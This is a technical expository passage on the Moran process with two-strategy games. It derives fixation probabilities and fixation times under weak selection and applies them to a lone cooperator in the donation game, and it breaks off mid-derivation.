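# Moran processes under weak selection and the slow evolution of cooperation in well-mixed finite populations

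## The Moran process with a game

The Moran process models a population of constant size. At each step one individual reproduces, with fitter individuals more likely to be chosen, and the offspring replaces a random member of the population. Population geneticists have used the model since 1958, mostly to study how a gene spreads or disappears in small populations. In 2004 game theorists adapted it to study the evolution of cooperation by letting an individual's fitness depend on how well it does in a game against the others.

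A cooperator gives something up so that someone else benefits, while a defector gives up nothing but accepts benefits from others. Evolutionary game theory, which John Maynard Smith and George Price began in the 1970s, traditionally treats the population as infinitely large. In such a population, a lone cooperator among defectors is certain to die out, because it gets nothing back for what it gives up and does worse than everyone around it. Theorists therefore thought that cooperation needed help to get started, such as several cooperators appearing at once or a cluster of them in one place. Nowak, Sasaki and colleagues (2004), in *Emergence of cooperation and evolutionary stability in finite populations*, describe this as the standard view and then argue against it.

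In a finite population, a lone cooperator's type is no longer certain to die out. The cooperator still has the lowest payoff, but reproduction is random and payoff only changes the odds. The cooperator may reproduce before it dies, its offspring may do the same, and occasionally the whole population ends up descended from it. Biologists call such a takeover fixation, and the probability that a single mutant's type reaches fixation is its fixation probability, written ρ. In the example below, with five individuals, ρ for the cooperator is about 13 percent.

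### The game

Each individual follows one of two strategies, A or B, and its offspring follow the same one. When two individuals meet, an A player gets a from another A player and b from a B player. A B player gets c from an A player and d from another B player. Where the game is about cooperation, A is the cooperator. The simplest such game is the donation game, in which a cooperator pays a cost K so that the partner gets a benefit G, with G greater than K and K greater than 0:

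| | meets a cooperator | meets a defector |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperator (A) gets | a = G − K | b = −K |
| Defector (B) gets | c = G | d = 0 |

Defecting yields exactly K more than cooperating, whoever the partner is. Yet two cooperators each get G − K, which is more than the zero that two defectors get. A game with this structure is a Prisoner's Dilemma.

The population is well-mixed, meaning that everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else. Where individuals live and whom they know makes no difference, so one number, i, is enough to describe the population: how many of its N members play A. Nobody plays against themselves. An A player therefore has N − 1 possible partners, of whom i − 1 play A and N − i play B, and the average payoffs are

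π_A(i) = [a(i − 1) + b(N − i)] / (N − 1)

π_B(i) = [c·i + d(N − i − 1)] / (N − 1)

Excluding self-play hurts cooperators, because each defector has one more cooperator among its possible partners than a cooperator does. In the donation game, a cooperator's average payoff is therefore lower than a defector's by K + G/(N − 1), whatever the mix of the two types. The second term approaches zero as the population grows, but in a population of five it is a quarter of the benefit.

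### The infinite population as a baseline

The usual model of an infinite population is the replicator equation. Let x be the share of A players. Under the equation this share changes at the rate

x(1 − x)[(a − b − c + d)x + b − d]

and the square bracket is simply A's average payoff minus B's. Traulsen and Hauert (2009), in *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics*, sort two-strategy games by what happens to its sign. If one strategy does better at every mix, as defection does in the Prisoner's Dilemma, it takes over from any mixed starting point. If each strategy does best against itself (a > c and d > b), then A takes over when its share starts above x* = (d − b)/(a − b − c + d) and dies out when it starts below, which makes x* an invasion barrier. And if each strategy does best against the other (a < c and b > d), the two coexist, with the share of A settling at that same x*.

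Under the deterministic replicator equation, the same starting share always leads to the same outcome, and a strategy that does worse when rare cannot spread from a single individual.

### One step with five individuals

A payoff can be negative, and a weight in a lottery cannot, so the model needs a rule for turning payoffs into fitness. Nowak and colleagues use

fitness = 1 − β + β × payoff

where β, the selection intensity, lies between 0 and 1. The 1 − β is background fitness and stands for everything in life that has nothing to do with the game. At β = 0 everyone has fitness 1 and the game is irrelevant. At β = 1 fitness is the payoff itself. Weak selection means a β so small that the game only nudges the odds.

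Suppose N = 5, the benefit is G = 3, the cost is K = 1 and β = 0.1, with one cooperator and four defectors. The cooperator meets only defectors, so its average payoff is −1 and its fitness is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. One of each defector's four possible partners is the cooperator, so each defector's average payoff is 3/4 and its fitness is 0.9 + 0.075 = 0.975. Total fitness is 0.8 + 4 × 0.975 = 4.7. The cooperator is therefore chosen to reproduce with probability 0.8/4.7, or 17.0 percent, compared with 20 percent if all five individuals were equally likely to be chosen.

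Then someone dies, each of the five with probability one fifth. The parent is not exempt.

The number of cooperators rises to two if the cooperator reproduces and a defector dies, which has probability 0.170 × 0.8 = 0.136. It drops to zero if a defector reproduces and the cooperator dies, which has probability 0.830 × 0.2 = 0.166. In the remaining 70 percent of cases, a defector replaces a defector or the cooperator's offspring replaces the cooperator, and the number stays at one. Most steps of a Moran process leave the number of cooperators unchanged, which adds to the time the process takes.

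For any i, write f(i) for the fitness of an A player and g(i) for that of a B player. The chance that the number of A players goes up by one is

T⁺(i) = i·f(i) / [i·f(i) + (N − i)·g(i)] × (N − i)/N

and the chance that it goes down by one is

T⁻(i) = (N − i)·g(i) / [i·f(i) + (N − i)·g(i)] × i/N

In each line the first factor is the chance that the right type reproduces and the second the chance that the other type loses a member. Here is the whole example:

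| Cooperators i | Payoff, cooperator | Payoff, defector | f(i) | g(i) | T⁺(i) | T⁻(i) | g(i)/f(i) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | 0.75 | 0.8 | 0.975 | 0.136 | 0.166 | 1.219 |
| 2 | −0.25 | 1.5 | 0.875 | 1.05 | 0.214 | 0.257 | 1.200 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 2.25 | 0.95 | 1.125 | 0.224 | 0.265 | 1.184 |
| 4 | 1.25 | 3 | 1.025 | 1.2 | 0.155 | 0.181 | 1.171 |

Cooperators and defectors both earn more as the number of cooperators grows, but defectors stay ahead by a constant 1.75 (K + G/4). The number of cooperators is always about 1.2 times as likely to fall by one as to rise by one. It moves between 1 and 4 until it reaches 0 or 5, where it stays because this version of the model has no mutation to bring back a lost type.

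The linear rule has a drawback. With a payoff as low as −1, fitness stays positive only if β is below one half, so payoffs put a ceiling on how strong selection can be. Many later papers use the exponential rule instead:

fitness = exp(β × payoff)

This is positive for every payoff and every β, and it makes the ratio g/f depend only on the difference between the two payoffs. Under the linear rule, the ratio also depends on their level. Adding 1 to all four payoffs in the example leaves the differences between them unchanged, but it raises the lone cooperator's chance of taking over from 13.4 to 14.0 percent under the linear rule. Under the exponential rule, the chance stays at 13.7 percent. When β is small, the two rules very nearly agree, so weak-selection results hardly depend on which rule is used.

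Reproduction in the model can also represent imitation. Traulsen and Hauert note that evolutionary games have a cultural interpretation, in which successful behaviors spread because people copy those who are doing well.

### The exact fixation probability

The number of A players can only move one rung at a time, and that makes an exact solution possible. Let φ(i) be the probability that A eventually takes over when i individuals play it now. At the ends of the ladder φ(0) = 0 and φ(N) = 1. In between, the population takes one step and then carries on from wherever it has landed:

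φ(i) = T⁻(i)·φ(i − 1) + [1 − T⁻(i) − T⁺(i)]·φ(i) + T⁺(i)·φ(i + 1)

The φ(i) on the left cancels against the one on the right, and what is left rearranges to

φ(i + 1) − φ(i) = [T⁻(i)/T⁺(i)] × [φ(i) − φ(i − 1)]

Each additional A player therefore raises A's fixation probability by the previous gain times T⁻(i)/T⁺(i). The head counts and the total fitness cancel in this ratio, leaving g(i)/f(i), the fitness of a B player divided by that of an A player.

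The first gain is φ(1) − φ(0), which is just φ(1), the quantity ρ that we are after. The second gain is ρ × g(1)/f(1), the third is ρ × g(1)/f(1) × g(2)/f(2), and so on up the ladder. Together the N gains have to carry φ from 0 to 1. Setting their sum equal to 1 and solving for ρ gives

ρ = 1 / (1 + Σ Π g(i)/f(i))

where the product Π runs over i from 1 to k and the sum Σ runs over k from 1 to N − 1. Each product measures how steep the climb has been up to rung k. Where B players are fitter the ratios exceed 1, the products grow, and ρ shrinks.

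For the five individuals above, the four products are 1.219, 1.463, 1.732 and 2.028. Adding 1 to their sum gives 7.441, so ρ = 1/7.441, or 13.4 percent. For a neutral mutant, whose fitness equals everyone else's, all the ratios are 1 and ρ is 1/N, here 20 percent. The cooperator's lower fitness therefore reduces ρ by only about a third.

The same algebra gives the probability that a lone B player takes over a population of N − 1 A players. B takes over exactly when A doesn't, so this probability is the increase in A's fixation probability from N − 1 A players to N, which is ρ times the product of all N − 1 ratios. In the example, a single defector takes over a group of cooperators with probability 0.134 × 2.028, or about 27 percent.

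Simulations agree with the formula. The textbook chapter *Moran Process* uses the example of a reading group of four students, three of whom cite a textbook and one a preprint. Two students who cite the same source each get a payoff of 3 if it is the textbook and 2 if it is the preprint. If their sources differ, the preprint citer gets 1 and the textbook citer gets 0. Fitness equals payoff, and the chapter sums payoffs over partners where the formulas above average them, which doesn't change the ratios. With one, two and three preprint citers, the ratios of a textbook citer's fitness to a preprint citer's are 2, 3/4 and 0. The last ratio is 0 because a lone textbook citer gets no payoff and so is never copied. The preprint's fixation probability is therefore ρ = 1/(1 + 2 + 1.5 + 0) = 2/9, or about 0.222. In 2,000 simulated runs, the preprint took over in a fraction 0.211 of them.

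### Why a large population is not an infinite one

In one sense, these small-population effects disappear as N grows. Traulsen and Hauert show that for large N the process splits into an average motion, which depends on T⁺ − T⁻, and a random scatter whose variance shrinks in proportion to 1/N. In the limit of infinite N, only the average motion remains, and it follows a replicator equation. They illustrate this with a game in which A dominates, using a closely related imitation rule. Starting from 20 percent A players, runs with 100 individuals soon spread out widely, while with 10,000 individuals the scatter is barely visible.

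But those runs start from a fixed share. A new mutant is one individual however large the population is, and one individual can always be unlucky. The plainest illustration is a mutant with constant fitness r, where the residents have fitness 1. Every ratio in the formula is then 1/r, the sum is a geometric series, and

ρ = (1 − 1/r) / (1 − 1/r^N)

In a large population, a mutant with a ten percent fitness advantage (r = 1.1) has a fixation probability ρ very close to 1 − 1/1.1, or one in eleven, and making the population bigger does not improve its chances. Similarly, for games, Antal and Scheuring (2006) found in *Fixation of strategies for an evolutionary game in finite populations* that the fixation probability of a dominating strategy tends to a constant below one as the population grows, a result they call particularly surprising.

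The infinite model is a better guide when the mutant is at a disadvantage. With G = 3, K = 1 and β = 0.1 still, and the exponential rule, raising the population from 5 to 100 cuts a lone cooperator's chance of fixation from 13.7 percent to less than four in a million. That chance is never zero, but it is negligible for most purposes. The result depends on how large N is compared with 1/β. With N = 100 and β = 0.001, the chance would be about 0.95 percent, close to the neutral 1 percent.

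A small population size can also reverse which strategy selection favors. *Evolutionary Game Dynamics in Finite Populations* (Taylor, Fudenberg and colleagues, 2004) gives the example a = 3.1, b = 1.02, c = 3, d = 1. In an infinite population A dominates, since 3.1 > 3 and 1.02 > 1. But when fitness equals payoff and the population is 21 or fewer, B does better on every test in the paper. A does better on all of them only when the population is 102 or more. This is again because individuals don't play against themselves. Playing A raises one's own payoff by at most 0.1 but raises each opponent's payoff by about 2. That benefit to opponents matters in a small population, where it goes to a few competitors, but has little effect in a large one, where it is spread among many.

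An extreme case is the game with a = c = 3 and b = d = 1, where an individual receives 3 from meeting an A player and 1 from meeting a B player, whatever its own strategy. A players therefore help their partners without lowering their own payoff. In an infinite population the two strategies have equal fitness. In a finite population, the products in the exact formula for the fixation probability simplify because the total payoff of a B player when i individuals play A equals that of an A player when i + 1 do. A lone A player has fixation probability ρ = 1/(2N), half the neutral value at every population size, while a lone B player among A players has one and a half times the neutral value. These ratios don't depend on N because the fitness difference and the amount of selection needed to affect fixation shrink in the same proportion as N grows.

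Taylor and colleagues apply two tests to a single mutant, asking whether it is fitter than the residents and whether its fixation probability is above 1/N. The infinite model doesn't distinguish the two tests, because there a type that does better when rare always increases. In a finite population, a type can be less fit than the residents while it is alone and still have a fixation probability above 1/N, because it does so well once there are a few of it. Applying both tests to A among B players and to B among A players allows sixteen combinations of answers. Taylor and colleagues prove that only eight can occur, compared with three kinds of game in the infinite model.

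They also show that as N goes to infinity, the eight scenarios always reduce to the three. For any fixed game, the infinite model is therefore right once N is large enough, but no finite N is large enough for every game. *On inferring evolutionary stability in finite populations using infinite population models* (2021) finds that for any finite population size, there are biologically sensible games in which selection favors a mutant's fixation while opposing its invasion.

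### How long a takeover takes

A probability of 13 percent leaves open whether the takeover needs ten steps or ten million. The relevant quantity is the conditional fixation time, the average number of steps from a single A player to a population of nothing else, counting only the runs in which that happens. Traulsen and Hauert derive it by a method from Antal and Scheuring. Let t(i) be the average time still to go when i individuals play A, and work with the product φ(i)·t(i). This product obeys the same one-step recursion as φ(i) itself, except that each step adds φ(i), one more tick of the clock weighted by the chance that the run is going to succeed. Climbing the ladder as before gives, for a single A player,

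t(1) = Σ Σ [φ(l)/T⁺(l)] × Π g(m)/f(m)

The outer sum runs over k from 1 to N − 1, the inner sum over l from 1 to k, and the product over m from l + 1 to k. The terms that share the same l add up to the average number of steps that a successful run spends with exactly l A players. Adding these averages for l from 1 to N − 1 gives the total time. The T⁺ in the denominator accounts for the steps in which the number of A players doesn't change, since a run stays longer at a count that rarely rises.

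For the five individuals, the four rungs take 5.2, 5.0, 4.8 and 4.7 steps, or 19.7 in all. This is just under four generations, where a generation is N steps, in which each individual reproduces once on average. Runs that end in the cooperators' extinction are much shorter, at about 8 steps. The unconditional fixation time is the average over all runs, whichever type wins, and is 9.6 steps here. Most cooperators that appear die out quickly, which lowers this average without making a successful takeover any faster, so it is worth checking which of the two times an author means.

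Both are averages, and Traulsen and Hauert note that the variance between runs is usually high, especially in games where the two strategies coexist.

### From genes to games

Moran (1958), in *Random processes in genetics*, did not consider games. Sewall Wright's model, the standard one at the time, replaces the entire population at once each generation. Moran instead let births and deaths happen one at a time, so that generations overlap, and obtained an exact solution for the case where genes mutate back and forth. Karlin and McGregor (1962), in *On a Genetics Model of Moran*, cite four papers that Moran published on such questions in 1958, one of which deals with selection.

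In the version with selection, each of two gene variants has a constant fitness. *The Mean Time for Absorption in a Process of Genetic Type* (Ewens, 1963) describes a process in which a random individual dies and is replaced by a newborn, whose type depends on the number of carriers of each variant and on the variants' relative advantages. Moran had already found the probability that a variant disappears, which is one minus the fixation probability given by the constant-fitness formula above. Ewens added the mean time until only one variant is left and calculated it for a population of twelve. Starting from a single carrier of a variant with no advantage, this takes 36.2 births and deaths on average. With a ten percent advantage, the variant is more likely to take over, but the mean time is slightly longer, at 37.2.

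Ewens also remarked that no exact expression was available for either the probability of elimination or the mean time in Wright's model. Nearly half a century later, Traulsen and Hauert say the same of its fixation probabilities. A whole generation can change at once in Wright's model, so the number of mutants can change by more than one at a time, unlike in Moran's. This largely explains why game theorists adopted Moran's model.

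The same four people added a game to the Moran process in two 2004 papers. Nowak and colleagues introduced a selection intensity, β, and used it to ask when a reciprocating cooperator can take over from defectors. Taylor and colleagues worked out the general theory of two-strategy games. They defined fitness as the total payoff over all partners, without β. Dividing by N − 1 to get the average payoff leaves the ratio g/f unchanged, so this is the same as setting β = 1 in Nowak and colleagues' paper. *Moran-type bounds for the fixation probability in a frequency-dependent Wright-Fisher model* (2016) points out that Taylor and colleagues' main theorems hold for every positive β up to 1.

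Papers differ on how much was new in 2004. *More can be better* (2022) dates the study of evolutionary games in finite populations to that year. Taylor and colleagues are more modest and list earlier work, including simulations from the late 1990s by David Fogel, Gary Fogel and Peter Andrews that used an equivalent selection rule, and a dispute over whether finite populations behave so differently from infinite ones. Altrock and Traulsen (2008), in *Fixation times in evolutionary games under weak selection*, make a narrower claim that fits the record better, which is that the 2004 model was the first to connect payoffs with reproductive fitness through weak selection in a finite population. The selection intensity β was the lasting addition. It changes at most the speed of the dynamics in the replicator equation, but in a finite population it determines how strongly the game affects the outcome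 relative to chance. When β is small enough, the long sums above reduce to one-line formulas.

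## A mutant with no advantage, or almost none

At β = 0 the numbers of the two types change only by chance, a process called drift. The formulas for weak selection are small corrections to this neutral case, which already accounts for most of the slowness of evolution in the model. The examples below use a population of N = 100 with a single new A player.

### One chance in a hundred

The newcomer's fixation probability of 1/N, here 1 percent, also follows from symmetry. If there is no further mutation, the whole population will eventually descend from one of its 100 present members. Nobody has an advantage, so each is equally likely to be that ancestor. With i A players, the chance that A takes over is therefore i/N. Traulsen, Pacheco and Nowak (2007), in *Pairwise comparison and selection temperature in evolutionary game dynamics*, credit this result to the geneticist Motoo Kimura.

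Similar reasoning shows that a lone neutral mutant's type has a 1/j chance of ever reaching j members. So in a population of 100, half of all such types reach two members, one in ten reaches ten, and one in fifty reaches half the population.

Most failures are also quick. With one A player, the number of A players goes up with probability 0.0099 per step and down with the same probability. It typically stays at one for about 50 steps, or half a generation, and is then equally likely to fall to zero or rise to two. Roughly half of all mutants have no descendants left after one generation, and roughly nine in ten have none after nine.

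The average times can be found from how long the population spends at each count. Altrock, Traulsen and Galla (2012) show in *The mechanics of stochastic slowdown in evolutionary games* that once the number of A players has reached some value j, the population spends N steps there on average, counting all its returns. This average is the same for every j because two effects cancel exactly. Near the ends, the count seldom changes, but when it does, it may well never return to j. In the middle, the count changes in half of all steps, but it nearly always comes back.

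A run that ends in takeover passes through every count from 1 to 99 and spends an average of 100 steps at each, so the conditional fixation time is N(N − 1) = 9,900 steps, or 99 generations. Across all runs, the population reaches count j with probability only 1/j, so it spends an average of N/j steps there. Summing over j gives an unconditional fixation time of N·H(N − 1) steps, where H(k) = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k. H(99) is about 5.18, so the average run lasts about 518 steps, or about 5 generations.

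Runs in which the mutant's type dies out last 423 steps on average. The mutant's type takes over in only one run in a hundred, but those runs are so long that they contribute 99 steps to the overall average of 518.

Successful takeovers are slow because nothing pushes the number of A players upward. It wanders up and down, and in a successful run it changes about 3,333 times on average, with 1,716 steps up and 1,617 steps down, for a net gain of 99. In the other two thirds of the 9,900 steps, it stays the same. *Fixation of strategies for an evolutionary game in finite populations* points out that a neutral takeover in a large population takes three times as long as one in a random walk that moves at every step.

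The names for these two times vary between papers. For example, *Absorption and fixation times for evolutionary processes on graphs* (Alcalde Cuesta, Guerberoff and Lozano Rojo, 2026) uses "absorption time" for the unconditional time and "fixation time" for the conditional one.

### Waiting for a mutant that succeeds

A takeover of 99 generations may sound slow, but there is usually a much longer wait before it starts. Suppose that each birth produces a mutant with probability μ = 0.0001 and that everyone currently plays B. Every step has exactly one birth, so an A player appears about once in 10,000 steps, or once in 100 generations. Only one in a hundred of these mutants succeeds. The average wait for the successful one is therefore

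1/(μρ) = 1/(0.0001 × 0.01) = 1,000,000 steps

which is 10,000 generations. The takeover adds about 1 percent to that.

For neutral mutants, the wait in generations is 1/μ whatever the population size, because a population twice as large produces twice as many mutants per generation but each has half the chance of taking over. The takeover takes N − 1 generations, so it is longer in larger populations. The two times would be equal at a μ of about 1/N, here 0.01, but the calculation would no longer make sense there because about a hundred further mutations would happen during each takeover. At μ = 0.0001 there is about one, which hardly matters because the number of mutants changes thousands of times during a takeover.

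Ashcroft, Traulsen and Galla (2015), in *When the mean is not enough*, show the two timescales in a single calculation. They start with 100 individuals, 35 of whom play A, in a game where each strategy does best against itself, and set the mutation rate at one in 100,000. The probabilities of finding everyone playing A or everyone playing B quickly approach the values they would have without mutation, which depend on the initial number of A players. Then, much more slowly, they move toward long-run values that don't depend on that number.

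The fixation probability affects the wait for a successful mutant but has no direct connection with the length of its takeover. A change that shortens one can lengthen the other. Hindersin and Traulsen (2014), in *Counterintuitive properties of the fixation time in network-structured populations*, study populations where individuals interact only with their neighbors on a network. They find that some networks raise the fixation probability of an advantageous mutant, so fewer mutations are needed before one succeeds, but slow down the takeover.

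### How weak is weak?

Now let the game matter a little. Traulsen and colleagues' approximations for small β imply that in each generation the share x of A players changes on average by

β × (A's payoff − B's payoff) × x(1 − x)

A rare type therefore grows or declines at a rate of β times the payoff difference. If the difference is about 1, selection takes about 1/β generations to change the type's share by a factor of 2.7. Drift takes about N generations to bring a lone mutant's type to fixation.

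Selection is weak when its timescale, about 1/β generations, is much longer than that of drift, about N generations. Chance then settles most runs before selection has had much effect. This condition amounts to Nβ being well below 1. More exactly, the product of N, β and the payoff differences must be well below 1, since doubling all the payoffs has the same effect as doubling β. In the population of 100, β = 0.001 gives selection a timescale of 1,000 generations, ten times that of drift, so selection is weak. With β = 0.1, the timescale is only 10 generations, and selection is not weak.

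Many researchers, including Traulsen and colleagues, define weak selection as a β much smaller than 1. But a small β only guarantees that selection has little effect on a single step, and small effects add up over the many steps of a takeover. In a population of 10,000 with β = 0.001, a mutant whose payoff is always 1 below the residents' has odds only 0.1 percent worse than a neutral mutant's in any one step. Its fixation probability is nevertheless about 2,200 times smaller than the neutral 1/N, because selection acts on a timescale of 1,000 generations and drift on one of 10,000.

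Traulsen and colleagues give two reasons for studying weak selection. Many formulas can only be derived in this limit, and any one game probably contributes only a little to an individual's fitness, which depends on many things, including many other games. The second reason is plausible, but it only concerns β. Whether Nβ is small also depends on the population size N, so researchers have to measure both β and N.

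### Payoffs as a small correction

With i individuals playing A, the difference between A's average payoff and B's is a straight line in i:

π_A(i) − π_B(i) = ui + v

where

u = (a − b − c + d)/(N − 1)

v = [N(b − d) − (a − d)]/(N − 1)

The slope u measures how A's advantage changes as A players become more common. The constant v is close to b − d in a large population, so it measures how well a rare A player does compared with the B players around it. In the donation game, u is zero and v is −K − G/(N − 1), the constant disadvantage found earlier.

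*Fixation times in evolutionary games under weak selection* gives all three quantities for the Moran process to first order in β, which means ignoring terms in β² and higher powers:

ρ ≈ 1/N + (N − 1)[(N + 1)u + 3v]β/(6N)

conditional time ≈ N(N − 1) × [1 − N(N − 2)uβ/36]

unconditional time ≈ N·H(N − 1) + vN[N + 1 − 2H(N)]β/2

The formula for ρ follows from the neutral process. A neutral run spends an average of N/i steps at count i. In each of those steps, selection adds an average of β(ui + v) × i(N − i)/N² A players, and each extra A player adds 1/N to the fixation probability. The product of these three quantities is β(ui + v)(N − i)/N², and its sum over all i is the correction to the neutral value 1/N. Because of the factor N − i, payoffs matter most when A players are few and matter less as they spread.

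Of u and v, the conditional time depends only on u and the unconditional time only on v.

A small constant advantage v for A has no first-order effect on the conditional time, which is the average time a single A player takes to take over when it succeeds. Antal and Scheuring proved that, for any game and any population size, this time is the same for a single A player among B players as for a single B player among A players. Their proof pairs each successful run with the same run played backward. If u is zero, A's constant advantage v is a constant disadvantage of the same size for B, so a term proportional to v would shorten one takeover and lengthen the other. Since the two times are equal, that term must be zero. The advantage does make changes in the number of A players slightly more frequent while they are in the minority and slightly less frequent once they are in the majority, but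 these effects cancel over a whole takeover.

The slope u doesn't cancel. If it is negative, A does relatively well when rare and relatively badly when common, which pulls the population back toward the middle and lengthens the takeover. A positive slope pushes the population toward the ends and shortens the takeover. The slope has this effect even when A has the higher payoff at every count, so a mutant with an advantage can take longer to take over than a neutral one, as a later section explains.

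A run reaches count i with probability 1/i. The u part of the payoff difference is proportional to i, so its effect on the unconditional time, averaged over runs, is equally strong at every count below N, apart from a factor that is symmetric about the middle. An upward push prolongs a run when A is in the minority, by moving it away from extinction, and shortens it when A is in the majority, by moving it closer to fixation. These two effects cancel exactly. The v part doesn't grow with i, so it acts mostly at small counts, where an upward push prolongs the run. A mutant that does well when rare takes longer to disappear, and this raises the average time because nearly all runs end in disappearance.

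The corrections also differ considerably in size. For N = 100 and β = 0.001, a constant payoff advantage of 1 raises the fixation probability from 1 percent to 1.05 percent, a 5 percent relative increase. If instead a − b − c + d equals 1, the takeover is shorter by 27 steps out of 9,900, or 0.3 percent. So under weak selection, the game has a modest effect on how long the population waits for a successful mutant and almost none on how long the takeover lasts.

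### Where the formulas stop working

The table compares the first-order formulas with exact values for N = 100 and a mutant whose payoff is always 1 higher than the residents' (u = 0, v = 1). The exact values use the exponential fitness rule, and times are in steps.

| β | ρ, formula | ρ, exact | Conditional time, formula | Conditional time, exact | Unconditional time, formula | Unconditional time, exact |
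|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1.05% | 1.05% | 9,900 | 9,899 | 522 | 522 |
| 0.01 | 1.50% | 1.57% | 9,900 | 9,764 | 563 | 562 |
| 0.1 | 5.95% | 9.52% | 9,900 | 5,439 | 971 | 741 |

At β = 0.01, where Nβ = 1, the formulas are still close, but at β = 0.1 they are badly wrong. For a mutant with a constant disadvantage of 1, the formula for ρ fails even sooner, giving a negative probability once β exceeds 2/(N − 1), or about 0.02. *Fixation times in evolutionary games under weak selection* compares the formulas with exact values and with averages over ten million simulated runs, also for N = 100, and concludes that the formulas hold up to a β of the order of 1/N.

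Traulsen and colleagues, however, write that many weak-selection results remain good approximations for much larger β. The table supports this for the direction of the effect on ρ, which the approximation gets right in all three rows, but not for the size of the effect.

In the last row, where selection is no longer weak, it shortens the wait for a successful mutant much more than it shortens the takeover. With μ = 0.0001, a fixation probability of 9.52 percent cuts the wait from 10,000 generations to about 1,050, while the takeover time falls only from 99 generations to 54.

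Traulsen and colleagues studied an alternative to the Moran process, in which a randomly chosen individual compares its payoff with that of another and is more likely to copy the other if the other is doing better. For small β, the fixation probability is the same as in the Moran process, but the times differ. If the payoffs are equal, the individual copies the other only half the time, so both neutral times double in the version that Altrock and Traulsen analyze. The conditional time still depends only on u, and the unconditional time only on v.

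### The opposite extreme

Altrock and colleagues work out the limit of the exponential rule as β goes to infinity when A has the higher payoff at every count. Only A players then reproduce, so the number of A players never falls, and it stays the same only when the offspring replaces another A player. With i A players, the offspring replaces a B player with probability (N − i)/N, so the next gain takes N/(N − i) steps on average. For a single mutant, these averages add up to N·H(N − 1) steps, or 518 for N = 100.

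This equals the neutral unconditional time, but the neutral 518 steps are an average over runs that nearly all end in the mutant's extinction. Here every run ends in takeover, and most of the time goes into replacing the last B players, with the last ten taking 293 steps. Hathcock and Strogatz (2018), in *Fitness dependence of the fixation-time distribution for evolutionary dynamics on graphs*, compare this to collecting coupons, where the last few take longest to find because most new coupons are duplicates. If offspring can't replace their own parent, the time is slightly shorter, (N − 1)·H(N − 1) steps or 513, a limit that Alcalde Cuesta and colleagues derive.

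The gap in takeover time between drift and strong selection widens as the population grows. In a population of 10,000, a neutral mutant takes 9,999 generations to take over, while one favored by the strongest possible selection takes about 10.

### Averages and single runs

Hathcock and Strogatz calculate how much the time to a neutral takeover varies between runs in large well-mixed populations. The average is about N² steps and the standard deviation about 0.54N². For N = 100, the average is 99 generations and the standard deviation is 54. They use the version of the process in which offspring don't replace their parent, which makes almost no difference here.

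The distribution is also lopsided, with a long tail of slow takeovers. Hathcock and Strogatz derive a formula for it and note that Kimura had found it earlier. For N = 100, the formula gives a most common duration of about 65 generations and a median of 87. About one takeover in eight finishes within 50 generations, and about one in 18 takes more than 200. They explain that, with no selection pushing it up or down, the number of mutants can wander for a very long time in many ways, but there are few ways for it to grow from one to the whole population much faster than usual.

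There is also a mathematical reason for this unpredictability. The total time has the same distribution as a sum of N − 1 independent random waits, each exponentially distributed, like the time until a radioactive atom decays. These waits don't correspond to stages of the takeover. In the neutral case, their averages are N²/2 steps, N²/6, N²/12 and so on, and the longest accounts for 50 of the 99 generations on average. An exponential wait has a standard deviation as large as its average, so much of the longest wait's unpredictability carries over to the total.

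Strong selection removes most of this spread. In the limit of infinite β, the standard deviation for N = 100 is about 1.3 generations around an average of 5.2. The spread also depends on the game. In some games where the two strategies coexist, Traulsen and colleagues find it so wide that the average is no longer a useful prediction.

Ashcroft and colleagues argue for calculating the whole distribution of fixation times and suggest the median as a useful summary when mutations are rare. They take the median over all runs, whichever type wins. If the long-run probabilities of finding everyone playing A or everyone playing B aren't too unequal, this median, unlike the mean, is about the time the probability distribution of the population's state takes to get halfway to its long-run form, by a standard measure of distance between distributions.

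The wait for a successful mutant is even less predictable than the takeover. It is close to exponentially distributed, so in the example, where the mean wait is 10,000 generations, the standard deviation is also about 10,000. The successful mutant appears within the first 1,000 generations in about one population in ten, and has still not appeared after 30,000 in about one in twenty.

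## One cooperator among defectors in a single-round Prisoner's Dilemma

In the donation game, a cooperator earns K + G/(N − 1) less than a defector at every stage of a takeover, from one cooperator among defectors to one defector among cooperators. Games with this property have "equal gains from switching", meaning that changing one's own strategy changes one's payoff by the same amount whatever the partner does.

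Selection opposes cooperators. They earn less than defectors however many cooperators there are, so under any rule that makes fitness rise with payoff, every ratio g(i)/f(i) in the exact formula exceeds 1 and ρ is below 1/N. This holds for every population size and every β above zero. Increasing the benefit G doesn't change this, because G affects ρ only through the cooperators' payoff shortfall, which grows with G.

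### Helping a competitor

The term G/(N − 1) arises because a cooperator can help everyone except itself. Each helpful act raises the average payoff of the other N − 1 individuals by G/(N − 1). Because reproduction depends on relative fitness, this increase disadvantages the cooperator just as the cost K does.

In a population of two, a cooperator can only help its competitor. With a benefit of G = 3 and a cost of K = 1, the cooperator's payoff is 4 lower than the defector's, and the help it gave accounts for 75 percent of that gap. With five individuals, the gap is 1.75 and help accounts for 43 percent of it. With 100, the gap is 1.03 and help accounts for 3 percent. Nowak and colleagues described this effect when they wrote that in very small populations "helping a competitor leads to a significant disadvantage".

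The same arithmetic also applies to harm. An individual that gives up K of its own payoff to reduce someone else's by G changes its payoff relative to the others' average by G/(N − 1) − K, which is a gain if the population is small enough. Biologists call such behavior spite. Taylor and colleagues trace the idea to William Hamilton's 1971 work and note that spite is most advantageous when there are only two players. They also cite a 1988 paper by Mark Schaffer, who pointed out that in a finite population the strategy with the highest absolute payoff need not have the highest relative payoff.

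### The chance of a takeover

To calculate how far the cooperator's chances fall below 1/N, we need a fitness rule, and the exponential rule gives the simplest answer. Cooney, Allen and Veller (2015), in *Assortment and the evolution of cooperation in a Moran process*, call the choice of rule mostly arbitrary but offer an interpretation of this one. If each meeting multiplies an individual's fitness by a factor close to 1, the combined effect of many meetings is an exponential function of the average payoff. McAvoy, Rao and Hauert (2021), in *Intriguing effects of selection intensity on the evolution of prosocial behaviors*, make a stronger case by proving that the exponential is the only rule, apart from a rescaling of β, that meets five conditions: fitness is never negative, it never falls as payoff rises, it changes continuously with payoff, selection intensity multiplies payoffs, and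 adding the same amount to everyone's payoff leaves the competition unchanged. The result relies heavily on the last condition, which is debatable because an extra meal may matter less to animals that are all well fed.

Under the exponential rule, g(i)/f(i) is the same number at every count:

γ = exp(β[K + G/(N − 1)])

The products in the exact formula are then γ, γ², and so on up to γ^(N − 1). Together with the leading 1 they form a geometric series whose sum is (γ^N − 1)/(γ − 1), so

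ρ = (γ − 1)/(γ^N − 1)

If i individuals cooperate at the start, adding up the first i terms gives

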